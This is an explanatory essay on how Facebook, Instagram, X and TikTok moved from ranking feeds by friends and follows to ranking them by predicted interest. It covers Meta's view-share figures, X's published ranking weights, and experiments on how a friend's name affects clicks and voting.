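# What is lost when social feeds rank by predicted interest instead of by friends and follows

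## How feeds moved from friends to predicted interest

A feed is the scrolling list of posts that a social media app shows when a user opens it. For most of the history of social media, these posts came from people and organisations the user had picked. Facebook users befriended one another and joined groups built around a school, a town or a hobby, while Instagram and Twitter users followed accounts. A platform's record of all these ties is its social graph, and the accounts in it that one user has befriended or followed are that user's follow list. Friend-based ranking means choosing and ordering posts mainly by these ties.

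Most large platforms now rank posts by predicted interest instead. A learned model estimates how a user will respond to a post, for instance by watching it to the end or sending it on, and the platform fills much of the feed with the highest-scoring posts, whoever made them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a term for what each method brings in. Its *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), a regular count of what Americans see on Facebook, defines connected content as posts from friends, from groups the user has joined and from Pages the user follows (a Page is the public presence of a business, celebrity or news outlet). Unconnected content comes from everyone else.

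Ties between people did more than supply posts. A friend who shared an article put a little of his reputation behind it. A follow list roughly showed what its owner cared about, and an author with followers had an audience that would still be there next week. A user puzzled by a post could usually trace it to somebody he knew, and so knew whom to blame. Friend-based feeds did some of these jobs badly, and a user with three hundred half-forgotten acquaintances could gain a good deal from an app that showed him posts by other people. What people lost or gained depends first on how far feeds actually moved away from friends and follows, which is harder to measure than the headline percentages suggest.

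### From friends' updates to strangers' videos

Facebook launched at Harvard in 2004 as a simple website for adding friends and seeing their posts, and it opened to the general public in 2006. Instagram started in 2010 with a feed of photos from followed accounts, and Facebook bought it two years later. The fullest public account of how the two apps then changed comes from an antitrust case over that purchase, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The US District Court for the District of Columbia had to decide which apps compete with each other, so it heard more than six weeks of testimony about what people do on them. It found that in the 2010s both apps mainly showed content from users' friends.

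Feeds did not move steadily away from friends. In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers and brands, which it described as promoting "meaningful social interactions". In August 2021, Facebook's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report*, by Stepanov, linked the large share of friends' posts in the feed to the company's past changes.

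TikTok reached the United States in the same year as that change. For its main screen, the For You page, a model searches the app's videos and uses what the user has done so far to predict which one she will most want to see next. A newcomer therefore gets a full feed without first connecting to anyone. By the start of 2025, more than 170 million Americans were using TikTok each month.

Meta responded with Reels, short videos by people the user does not know, recommended by a model. Reels came to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. *Widely Viewed Content Report, Fourth Quarter 2021* (Stepanov, 2022) dates the US launch on Facebook to late September. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that Reels ended up in every tab of the app in some form. TikTok meanwhile moved toward friend networks, encouraging users to import their Facebook and Instagram friends and their phone contacts.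 It told Australian regulators that its own videos, Reels and YouTube's Shorts were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable".

In 2022 Meta extended the approach from a video format to the whole feed. PR Daily's *No one is making 'NyQuil chicken' and YouTube's busted dislike button* quoted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that AI recommendations from accounts the user did not follow made up about 15% of a person's Facebook feed and slightly more on Instagram. He expected both numbers to more than double. Platformer subtitled its article *The big Facebook pivot arrives* "Goodbye to the old feed, hello discovery engine." Twitter, now X, named its recommended feed For You in January 2023 and placed it beside a Following tab for the accounts a user has chosen. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) described a first era of social media, in which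 all content came from friends, family and followed accounts, and a second that began when the company added creators' content.

The court identified other causes besides competition from TikTok. Mobile data had become fast and cheap enough for people to watch video anywhere, and models had become good enough to search billions of posts for the few that would hold one person's attention. Friends had also begun to post less in public, so Meta had fewer of their posts to show.

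### What the measurements give

Meta's quarterly reports break down views in Facebook's US Feed, excluding ads, by where each post came from. In the first report, for the second quarter of 2021, friends and family accounted for 57% of views. For the last quarter of that year, Stimolo (2022), in *Meta: most viewed content on Facebook*, reported 10.7% from recommendations. Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Report Reveals Most Popular Posts and Pages* listed separate shares for friends' posts with and without links. The friends' figure for that quarter adds the two shares. Search Engine Journal (2022) also covered the following quarter. The figures for the third quarter of 2024 come from Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2024). The shares of time come from internal Meta breakdowns and from testimony made public through the antitrust trial.

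| Period | What the figure counts | Friends | Unconnected or recommended | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2021 | Views in US Facebook Feed | 57%* | – | Stepanov |
| Q4 2021 | Views in US Facebook Feed | 51.1%* | 10.7% | Stimolo; Search Engine Journal |
| Q1 2022 | Views in US Facebook Feed | 49.1%* | 11.7% | Search Engine Journal |
| Q3 2024 | Views in US Facebook Feed | 30.6% | 31.9% | Meta |
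| Q1 2026 | Views in US Facebook Feed | 19.2% | 39.0% | Meta |
| Q2 2026 | Views in US Facebook Feed | 20.2% | 36.6% | Meta |
| January 2025 | Americans' time on Facebook | 17% | – | US District Court |
| January 2025 | Americans' time on Instagram | 7% | – | US District Court |
| Testimony of April 2025 | Time on TikTok | – | Over 70%, on the For You page | US District Court |

*\* Includes other people the user followed, as well as friends.*

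At face value, friends' share of Facebook views fell by about two-thirds in under five years, while the unconnected share rose to more than three and a half times its late-2021 level. The shares for groups and Pages held up much better. Zuckerman (2021), in *What content is popular on Facebook?*, gave 19.3% for groups and 14.3% for Pages in the first report. In the second quarter of 2026, groups stood at 14.6% and the category that now covers Pages at 14.8%. The feed therefore still includes content from sources people chose to follow.

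In the third quarter of 2024, link-free posts from friends or joined groups made up 44.6% of views in Feed, against 30.7% for link-free unconnected posts. By the first quarter of 2026, the figures were 33.0% and 38.8%. In its reports for both 2026 quarters, Meta still describes seeing link-free posts from friends or joined groups as "by far" the most common experience in Feed, which was accurate in the 2024 quarter but is now out of date.

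The trial evidence also shows that between January 2023 and January 2025, the share of time Americans on Facebook spent on friends' content fell by almost a quarter, from an implied starting share of roughly 22%. On Instagram it fell by more than a third. Over the same two years, the share spent on Reels more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram.

### Why the figures do not form a single line

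The 57% figure for 2021 is a share of views and the 17% figure for 2025 is a share of time, so the difference between them does not measure the decline of friends on Facebook. According to the companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, a view occurs when a post covers at least half the screen for at least a quarter of a second, and a video counts even if the user does not watch it. Suppose a user scrolls past five friends' photos at two seconds each and watches five strangers' videos for eighteen seconds each. Friends then have half of the views and a tenth of the time. When strangers' videos hold users longer than friends' posts do, friends have a larger share of views than of time.

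Meta's view counts cover only Feed, excluding the carousel at the top and whatever people watch elsewhere in the app, while the time shares cover all of Facebook.

The 57% of views that Facebook attributed to "family and friends" covered both friends and people followed, SiliconANGLE (2021) reported at the time, so it could include posts from a stranger whose personal profile the user followed. An older companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2024) still used that definition. The report's table for the third quarter of 2024 instead has a column for "friends followed", and a column for posts a user sees as a "public follower" replaces the one for Pages. In its log of changes to the report, Meta mentions only the second change, which it describes as a new title reflecting a change in how it tracks public following, with no effect on how users viewed content.

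Friends, groups and Pages together accounted for 85.3% of views in the first quarter of 2022. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) reported 73.5% for friends and groups, with a bug that showed Pages at zero. One quarter later, friends, groups and public following together accounted for 56.5%. The share fell about 12 points over more than two years and then 17 points in three months, even though the 73.5% may not have included Pages. What people saw is unlikely to have changed so abruptly, so some of the drop probably comes from how views were counted.

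It is not clear where those views went. If Meta had moved followed strangers from the friends column to the public-follower column, the public-follower share should have grown, but it was 11.2% in late 2024, below the 15.7% that Pages had in early 2022. Over the same period, the "other" category rose from 3.0% to 11.6%, and by mid-2026 it had reached 13.8%. Meta describes this category as "less common products, such as Events, and logging discrepancies". For about one view in seven, nobody outside the company can tell whether the post was shown because of a friend or follow connection or because of predicted interest. Meta warns that historical comparisons may be imperfect and acknowledges in its companion guide that no external party has reviewed the report.

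It is safer to compare only quarters that use the same definition. Under the old definition, the share from friends and people followed fell from 57% to 49.1% in the nine months to early 2022. Under the new one, the share from friends fell from 30.6% to 19.2% between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, while the share of unconnected posts rose by 7.1 points. The internal figures on time also show a decline for friends, so there is little doubt about the direction. It is unclear how much of the 18-point gap between the two periods reflects a real change in the feed.

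Estimates of how much of a feed comes from friends can differ even for the same month. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that friends' original posts made up fewer than 15% of the posts users saw in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's. Another exhibit, from January 2025, put the figure for Facebook at 25%, which the court suggested might include posts that friends had reshared. The higher figure fits Meta's public series, which fell from 30.6% in late 2024 to 19.2% in early 2026, so the public series likely counts reshares too. The lower number is more useful for someone who opens Facebook to learn how his cousins are doing. The higher number also captures posts by strangers that a cousin chose to pass on.

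The trend reversed slightly in the second quarter of 2026, when the friends' share rose 1.0 point from the previous quarter, the share of unconnected posts fell 2.4 points, and "other" rose about one point. Meta gave no reason in its report. One quarter is too little to establish a change in direction, especially since counting changes have moved the totals by far more, and the friends' share was still well below its level of late 2024. As of 23 November 2026, Meta had published no later figures. Meta switched from quarterly to half-yearly publication with *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and the breakdown for the last quarter of 2025 came out in March 2026, so the next figures will probably arrive in early 2027.

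## How the two kinds of ranking work

In 2016 Instagram users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, according to a company figure cited in an essay on recommendation algorithms from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. The accounts they followed posted more than they had time to look at. Even a feed of only friends' posts therefore needs a way to decide which come first.

Friend-based and predicted-interest systems follow much the same steps to build a feed. The software collects posts it might show, which engineers call candidates, and scores each one. It removes posts that break some rule, sorts the rest by score and shows the top ones. The two kinds of system differ in where they look for candidates and in what goes into the score.

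### Facebook's early formula

Facebook engineers described their method at the company's developer conference in April 2010, under the name EdgeRank. An "edge" was any interaction with a post, such as writing it, commenting on it, liking it or tagging someone in it. Each edge contributed three numbers multiplied together, and the score of the post was the sum over all its edges:

score = Σ (affinity × type weight × time decay)

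Affinity was Facebook's estimate of how close the viewer was to the person behind the interaction, based on behaviour such as how often the viewer messaged that person or looked at their profile. The type weight made a comment count for more than a like. The time decay factor shrank as the interaction got older, which moved older news down the feed.

The three numbers are multiplied together, so reactions from strangers, whose affinity with the viewer is zero, add nothing to a post's score, however many there are. The terms are added up, so each friend who reacts to a post raises its score. A dull announcement from a distant acquaintance could reach the top if several close friends congratulated her.

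Even this formula depended only partly on users' choices. Users chose which people could have an affinity above zero, and Facebook's software calculated how high each person's affinity was. Within a few years Facebook had replaced the formula with a machine-learning model, which still drew mostly on posts from friends and Pages.

The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that in the 2000s neither Facebook nor Twitter let users reshare a post from their feed, so people saw only what their contacts had written. Resharing later let a stranger's post appear in a user's feed if a friend passed it on, so posts could travel from person to person through the network. Twitter worked almost entirely this way until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016.

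### Twitter's 2023 system

Twitter published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. The system already scored posts by predicted engagement, but it based much of that prediction on the social graph.

About half of the posts came from accounts the user followed, according to the description X published with the code. BestHub's *Overview of Twitter's Open‑Source Recommendation Algorithm Architecture* summarises the two methods the system used to find the rest. One searched the social graph for posts that people the user followed, or people similar to the user, had recently interacted with. The other compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place users near posts they are likely to enjoy. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), University of St. Gallen researchers who audited the code after a large update in 2025, put the total at about 1,700 candidate posts each time a user opened the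 feed.

The engineers had also built several measures of the relationships between users. A model called Real Graph predicted how likely one user was to interact with another, and the ranking of posts from followed accounts relied heavily on it. A separate service counted things like how many of the accounts a user followed had liked a given author's posts. Tweepcred gave every user a reputation score using PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. An account gets a high score if accounts with high scores point to it. These measures are hand-engineered features, meaning inputs that someone chose to measure and wrote code to compute.

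A neural network then predicted the chance of each of several actions, and the system multiplied each chance by a fixed weight. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a reading of the released code, gives weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. A reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 150 times as much as a like. Predicted complaints had a large negative weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed this, because users could improve their feeds by taking a little time to mark what they did not want.

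Some of Twitter's ranking rules had nothing to do with friendship or interest. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, found that paying for a Twitter Blue subscription could double the score of a user's posts among non-followers and quadruple it among followers.

### X's 2026 system

X replaced this code with a new repository in January 2026, and X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to update it every four weeks. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) described the release as the complete source code, but Heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reported that readers could follow the structure but not tell how the system weighed one post against another. An update in May added a small trained model that outsiders could run. X released the weights themselves on 13 August.

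X (2026) describes the process in the notes to its May release. When a user opens the For You feed, the system fetches their recent likes, replies and other actions, and the list of accounts they follow. It then draws candidate posts from two main sources. Thunder, a store of recent posts, supplies those from followed accounts. Phoenix, the learned part of the system, searches the whole platform for posts that suit the user. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything by people they have blocked or muted, and Phoenix scores the rest. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, a few thousand candidates go in, 50 are kept after scoring and 35 are shown. The system keeps the extra 15 because a final check for spam and violent content may remove some posts.

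#### Finding strangers' posts

Phoenix has to search a collection far too large for a slow, careful model to score post by post, so it uses a design called two towers. One neural network turns the user into an embedding, and another does the same for each post. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023), which describes the similar method behind Instagram's Explore page, explains that neither network needs the other's input. A platform can therefore compute the embeddings of posts in advance and only has to compare them with the user's when he opens the app.

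The system compares the two lists by taking their dot product, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. Suppose embeddings were only two numbers long and a user had (0.9, 0.2). A video about mending bicycles at (0.8, 0.1) would get 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a piece of celebrity gossip at (0.1, 0.9) would get 0.27. The bicycle video would become a candidate and the gossip probably would not. Real embeddings are much longer (the small model that X released in May uses 256 numbers), and no one assigns a meaning to each number. Instead, training adjusts the networks until users and the posts they engaged with tend to have high dot products.

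In this way the system learns about Ben from people he has never met. If users with histories like his keep watching a certain video to the end, training places that video close to them and therefore close to him. Twitter's older method, SimClusters, was similar but coarser, sorting users and posts into 145,000 communities, each built around a cluster of influential users. Twitter refreshed these communities every three weeks. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the August release, reports that X still uses SimClusters alongside Phoenix.

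#### Scoring them

Phoenix scores posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. X adapted the design from Grok-1, an early model by its sister company xAI. The transformer uses a sequence of the user's past actions to predict what they will do with each candidate post, much as a chatbot uses a sequence of words to predict the next one. It scores each candidate separately, so the other posts in the batch don't affect the prediction.

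The May notes list fifteen predicted actions. Among them are liking, replying, reposting, quoting, opening a photo, watching a video, lingering, following the author, marking the post "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. JOPR counted about sixty predictions in the August code, including some for quantities such as seconds of viewing. The score is again a sum:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

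Companies rank posts by momentary actions, such as a like or a skipped video, because they can measure these within seconds. A company may also care about revenue or whether users are still happy next year, but the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that no one can measure how showing a particular post to a particular person now affects those goals. Companies differ in which actions they count. YouTube once ranked by clicks, which led to widespread misleading thumbnails, so in 2012 it switched to expected watch time.

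In August, X's ranking formula weighted a like at 0.5, a repost at 1, a reply at 5, sending the post in a private message at 5, and copying its link at 20. It weighted "Not interested" at −43.2, muting the author at −58.8, and reporting the post at −234. Many readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov reports that X's developers added a note the next day to correct this. The formula multiplies each weight by the chance that this particular viewer will take that action, and it does not use the number of reports the post has already received. Since a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, the report term takes away less than half of what the like term adds on a typical post. A large weight may therefore just mean that an action is rare, so the list is a poor guide to what X values most.

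X also keeps changing the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, a user who reads each release with an AI model, reports that the early December code weighted a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72. The penalty was larger than in August in absolute terms but slightly milder relative to a like, equal to about 79 likes instead of 86. In October Musk announced models that would better predict viewing time and whether a user reads a post to the end, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) called the effect on feeds uncertain.

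### A friend's update and a stranger's video

Suppose Ben's friend Ana posts that she has moved into a new flat, and a stranger posts a funny video about a removal van. All the affinities, decays and probabilities below are invented, and so are the type weights in Facebook's formula.

Under Facebook's early formula, Ana's post has one edge from Ana. Ben is close to her (affinity 0.8), a new post has a type weight of 1, and the post is half a day old (decay 0.5), so this edge scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.40. Their friend Carl has just commented, which adds a second edge. Ben is less close to Carl (affinity 0.3), a comment has a type weight of 0.8, and this one is recent (decay 0.9), so it adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.22. Ana's post scores 0.62 in total, and the video scores zero. If Carl reshares the video, it scores 0.3 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.27 and appears below Ana's post in Ben's feed.

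For the other kind of ranking, the table takes six of X's August weights and combines them with invented predictions for Ben.

| Action | Weight | Ana's update: prediction | Adds | Stranger's video: prediction | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 | 12% | 0.06 |
| Reply | 5 | 4% | 0.20 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Send in a private message | 5 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 3% | 0.15 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1.5% | 0.30 |
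| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.04 | 0.4% | −0.17 |
| Viewing time, per second | 0.004 | 5 seconds | 0.02 | 40 seconds | 0.16 |
| Sum | | | 0.31 | | 0.55 |

The video scores higher than Ana's post, mostly because Ben might share it, even though he is more likely to like Ana's post and four times as likely to reply to it. X then multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account that posted it. This lowers the video's score to 0.41, which is still higher than the score of Ana's post.

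Another rule reverses the result. If two users follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for their original posts, raising it from 5 to 20. Ana's reply term rises from 0.20 to 0.80 and her total to 0.91, more than twice the video's. But if Ben hardly ever answers her, so that the predicted chance of a reply is 0.5%, her post scores only 0.21 even with the bonus and ranks below the video again. JOPR describes the rule as a boost for posts from friends whom the user is predicted to answer. It therefore adds almost nothing to the score of a friend whose news Ben enjoys reading but doesn't answer.

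### How much X still sets by hand

In its notes to the May release, X wrote, "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system." A heuristic is a rule of thumb that somebody writes into the code. Further down, X makes the narrower claim that the system needs no manual feature engineering for content relevance.

This accurately describes a change in what goes into the ranking model. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a walkthrough of the May code, contrasts the hundreds of hand-engineered features in the 2023 system with the new system's single transformer, which has "a handful of pipes around it". The old ranking relied on Real Graph's separate estimate of how close Ben is to Ana, while the new model has to infer from Ben's history that he tends to answer her.

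The claim is not true of the feed, because the same notes list two adjustments that run after the model, one for authors who appear repeatedly and one for posts from accounts the user does not follow. The August code gives their sizes.

The author-diversity penalty stops one busy account from filling the feed. An author's highest-scoring post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, and no post keeps less than 25%. These figures fit the rule 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of the author's posts already counted. The penalty applies to a friend on holiday who posts eight photos in a morning as much as to a news outlet.

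With the discount of 0.75, a stranger's post needs a score a third higher, before the discount, to rank equally with an original post from a followed account. Bekavac and Mayer found the same 0.75 in the previous code as a default that X could override in operation, so the rewrite seems to have carried over an old hand-set value. According to JOPR, the discount now also covers replies and reposts by accounts the user follows. If Ana reposts a stranger's article, X marks it down as if it had come directly from the stranger, whereas under Facebook's formula her reshare would have given the article its score.

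In August the system could also lift one new post at a time, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. A last step separates posts that are too similar. Following an author also removes 26 of the checks that might otherwise hide her posts. This seems sound, since a spam detector tuned to catch nearly everything will sometimes flag legitimate posts, and hiding a post is a worse mistake when the user has chosen to follow its author.

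X has kept adding rules since. In November it introduced labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and it says that predicted replies to such posts no longer count. Mick found that the system had begun checking these labels in early December, though he could not confirm that they already changed the ranking. The transformer learns to predict what users will do, but people at X set the weights by hand. It may estimate a 1.5% probability that Ben will copy a link, for example, but they decided that copying should count forty times as much as liking.

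X has published a lot of code, but it can change settings outside those files, so outsiders can't tell exactly how the ranking runs in practice.

### Three uses of the social graph

A follow used to do three things at once. It added the author's posts to the pool of candidates for the user's feed, served as a signal to rank them above others, and gave the author a lasting audience. In a chronological feed these amount to the same thing, because the feed shows every post from the accounts a user follows and nothing else. In a ranked feed, one can happen without the others. If Ben follows Ana, her posts may enter his pool every time but never reach his screen, so she loses him as a reader even though he still follows her.

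| System | Pool of candidates | Signal in scoring | Author's audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2010 | Posts that friends and Pages wrote or reacted to | Affinity multiplies every term | Friends, and their friends when they react |
| Twitter, 2023 | About half from followed accounts | Real Graph, counts of followed users' likes, reputation | Followers, plus strangers the system finds |
| X, 2026 | Followed accounts are one of two main sources | Discount for strangers, bonus for mutual follows, whatever the model learns from history | Followers' pools include the author's posts, with no promise of a view |
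| Facebook and Instagram now | Connected and unconnected content together | Past interaction with the author, on Instagram at least | Partly followers, partly people the system picks for each post |
| TikTok's For You page | The whole platform | Accounts followed, as one signal among many | Chosen afresh for each video |

X has kept more of the follow graph than its announcement suggests. Posts from followed accounts still have their own route into the pool of candidate posts, and the bonus for mutual follows makes the score depend again on ties between particular people. In one respect the rules favour the graph more than before, since by Mick's reading strangers now see only original posts, and a reply or repost can reach only people who already follow its author.

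Facebook still draws candidate posts from friends, groups and followed Pages, which supplied about half of the views in its US Feed in mid-2026. The best public evidence on how these connections affect scoring is about Instagram. In a 2021 explanation of the app's ranking, Instagram head Adam Mosseri listed the user's history of interacting with the person who posted among the main signals for the home feed. Unlike X, Meta has not released ranking code, so outsiders can't tell how much that history counts compared with, say, expected viewing time.

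TikTok has gone furthest in ranking by predicted interest. *How TikTok recommends videos #ForYou*, which the company published in June 2020, lists the signals its system uses. These are the user's interactions (videos liked or shared, comments, accounts followed), information about the video (such as captions, sounds and hashtags), and device settings (such as language and country), which count for less. Finishing a longer video is a strong sign of interest. New users can pick some topics to start with, and the feed generally avoids showing two videos in a row by the same creator, a hand-written rule much like X's penalty. TikTok also stated that neither creators' follower counts nor the success of their earlier videos were direct factors. Accounts with many followers still tend to get more views because more people come across their videos.

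Even a feed ranked by predicted interest makes some use of the social graph, since the accounts a user follows are among its signals. The Knight First Amendment Institute treats a feed with no social network behind it as an idealised model and notes that no large platform fits it purely.

### Learning from people without naming them

Predicted-interest ranking still depends on people, because the systems learn almost entirely from what users do. Ben sees the removal-van video because thousands of others watched it, sent it on or scrolled past, and because the ones who behaved like him mostly enjoyed it. In that sense, far more people help choose his feed than he ever had as friends. In its comments on the August code, X says that a user's reaction mainly affects what the system recommends to people with similar behaviour.

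Ben did not choose the people whose viewing habits shape his TikTok feed, and he cannot find out who they are. They did not mean to recommend anything to him. On the old Facebook, Ben could stop following Carl if he disliked what Carl reshared. On TikTok, the people who shape his feed appear nowhere on the screen, so if their taste begins to bore him, he can only behave differently and wait for the model to match him with other users. When a feed switches from ranking by follows to ranking by predicted interest, users lose ties that they chose and can name.

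There are signs that platforms will also come to depend less on behaviour. A system that learns from reactions has little information about a new post that nobody has seen, but a large language model (LLM) can predict interest immediately from the post's text or pictures. On Meta's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Zuckerberg said that the company was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising (quoted in Bekavac and Mayer). X already runs a separate service that reads posts to categorise them and detect spam. If such models come to do much of the ranking, platforms could choose a post's first viewers before anyone has reacted to it.

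## What a share from someone you know conveys

When Carl reshares the removal-van video, Ben sees the same clip that a model might have picked for him, but with Carl's name above it. Ben can see that someone he knows watched the video and thought it worth passing on. Carl also had a rough idea of who would see it. If the clip is dull or its story is false, Ben can tell Carl so under the post or the next time they meet, which he can't do with the strangers whose viewing shapes his TikTok feed.

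Shares of this kind once made up much of the feed. *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than a quarter of the posts Facebook users saw were reshares.

### Friendship as collateral

*Trust and Social Collateral* (Karlan, Mobius and colleagues, 2009) presents an economic model of why a personal connection can make someone's word believable. It treats friendship as collateral that a borrower forfeits if he doesn't repay.

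Suppose Carl wants to borrow Ben's car, and no court would make him return it. Their friendship is worth 2 to each of them, in the same units as the car. Ben will lend a car worth up to 2, because with anything more valuable Carl would do better to keep the car and lose the friend. Now suppose Ana is friends with both. Her friendship with Carl is worth 3 and her friendship with Ben is worth 4. She can vouch for Carl by promising to compensate Ben if the car disappears. Carl would pay Ana up to 3 to keep her as a friend, and she would pass on up to 4 to keep Ben. The chain through Ana therefore supports a loan of 3, the value of its weaker link, and Ben can now lend a car worth up to 5. In a larger network, the calculation adds up all the separate chains between two people:

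trust = Σ (value of the weakest link in each chain)

Two people who have never met can have a positive total if they share friends.

Karlan and colleagues also apply the model to job recommendations. An employer can believe a recommender only if the trust between them is worth more than the difference in profit between a good hire and a bad one. Otherwise a weak candidate could afford to bribe the recommender.

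A share is a small recommendation, and a dishonest one can lose the sharer a friend. Suppose a company offers Carl £50 to tell Ben that a bad mattress is good, and Carl values Ben's friendship at £200. If Carl thinks there is an even chance that Ben will find out and drop him, his expected loss from lying is £100, so he refuses. If he thinks the chance is one in ten, his expected loss is £20, so he takes the money. Someone with no friends to lose, such as a spammer, does not risk this loss.

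The best evidence for the model comes from lending. Karlan and colleagues compared borrowing with the time people spent together in two poor shantytowns in Peru, where 46% of households had recently borrowed from people they knew. Adding a link in the top third for time spent together made a loan 2.7 times as likely. Chains through a third person had similar effects to direct ties, and borrowing depended on the chain's weakest link, which altruism alone would not predict.

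The model fits a feed less well. In the model, everybody sees whether the borrower returned the car, but Ben may never learn that an article Carl shared was wrong. Collateral also deters lies but does little to prevent honest mistakes, because if Carl believes a rumour, he doesn't think he is risking anything by sharing it. The model also gives a reason to prefer strangers for some purposes. Karlan and colleagues conclude that tight networks work best for exchanging valuable things, while large, loose ones are better for small favours such as information. Ben loses only ten seconds to a bad video, so for content like that a wider choice may be more useful to him than a guarantor.

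### Testing the effect of a friend's name

Friends tend to have similar tastes, which makes ordinary data on sharing hard to interpret. If people often click on things their friends have clicked on, the friend's name may have persuaded them, or they may have liked the item anyway. An experiment can separate the two explanations by keeping the friend and the item the same and varying only whether the friend's name appears.

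*Social Influence in Social Advertising* (Bakshy, Eckles and colleagues, 2012) reports two experiments on the effect of showing friends' names with ads on Facebook. In the first, 5.7 million users saw ads for Pages that at least one of their friends had liked. A line of small grey text under each ad gave either one friend's name or the total number of people who liked the Page. For users with exactly one such friend, showing the name instead of the total raised clicks by 5.2% and likes of the Page by 10.3%. In the second experiment, with 23 million users, naming two friends instead of one raised clicks by 10.3% among those who had two to name.

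Bakshy and colleagues measured how close a friendship was by the fraction of a user's comments and messages that went to that friend. Showing the friend's name had a larger effect when the friend was close. Even when no name appeared, users responded more to ads for Pages that close friends liked, as one would expect if close friends have similar tastes. The experiment could not randomly assign close friendships, so some of the difference between close and distant friends may reflect other differences between the users.

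The effect was much larger on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social app. *Social Advertising Effectiveness Across Products* (Huang, Aral and colleagues, 2020) tested ads for 71 products in users' feeds over three weeks from December 2015. Users were 33.75% more likely to click an ad when it showed a friend's like than when it showed no like, or about 16% more likely in an analysis with more controls. Part of the difference from Facebook comes from what the control groups saw. Facebook's control group still saw how many people liked the Page, so its experiment measured only the effect of adding a friend's name. WeChat's control group saw no likes, so its result also includes any effect of seeing that someone liked the ad.

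The WeChat results give only partial support to the idea that friends vouch for quality. If they do, their likes should matter most for products that people can judge only by using them. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between those products and ones whose quality buyers can check in advance. Likes had about 15% more effect for goods that signal status, which suggests that users cared what their friends would think of them. However, friends had more influence when they had read more than the viewer about that type of product, which suggests that people also take some account of who knows more. Friends who had exchanged messages with the viewer in the previous month had more influence too.

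For 32 of the 71 products, a friend's like made no detectable difference.

### Friends' faces on election day

Voting takes more effort than clicking on an ad, and public records show who voted. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook ran an experiment on every adult American who opened the site. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) compared three randomly chosen groups.

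| Message at the top of the feed | Users | Clicked "I Voted" | Turnout compared with no message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to vote, with up to six faces of friends who had clicked "I Voted" | 60,055,176 | 20.04% | +0.39 points |
| The same reminder without faces | 611,044 | 17.96% | 0.00 points |
| None | 613,096 | No button | – |

The turnout figures come from 6.3 million users matched to voting records. The reminder by itself had no measurable effect, so the faces account for the whole difference. Even with so many users, the estimate has a standard error of 0.17 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.7 points.

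Bond and colleagues also studied the friends of people who received the message. They classed friendships as close if they were in the top fifth by frequency of interaction on Facebook, which gave the average user about ten close friends and 139 others. Each close friend who saw the message with faces raised a user's own chance of voting by about 0.22 percentage points. Ordinary friends had no detectable effect on voting, though they did affect whether people clicked the button. The researchers estimate that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends. They acknowledge that some of this influence may have happened in face-to-face conversations that the message only prompted.

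The 2010 experiment had combined a banner, which showed a reminder and friends' names, with ordinary feed stories reporting that a friend had voted. A repeat two years later, reported in *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017), tested them separately and together. Together they raised turnout by 0.24 points, after adjustment for whether people had voted in 2010. Neither had a clear effect by itself. The estimate for the feed stories was 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.26. These stories resemble a normal post from a friend more than anything else in the two experiments does, so the well-known 2010 result is weak evidence about the effect of such posts.

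### Copying what friends can see

In both the voting and the Facebook ad experiments, friends had more effect on what people did in public than on what they did in private. Friends' faces raised clicks on the "I Voted" button, which told friends that the user had voted, by 2.08 points, more than five times the effect on turnout. They raised clicks on a link to find a polling place by 0.26 points, and friends could not see those clicks. In the ad experiment, a friend's name raised likes of a Page, which friends can generally see, by about twice as much as clicks. Liking and clicking are different acts, so visibility may not explain the whole gap. In *The Effectiveness of Social Advertising*, Huang also distinguishes public likes from private clicks in a WeChat experiment.

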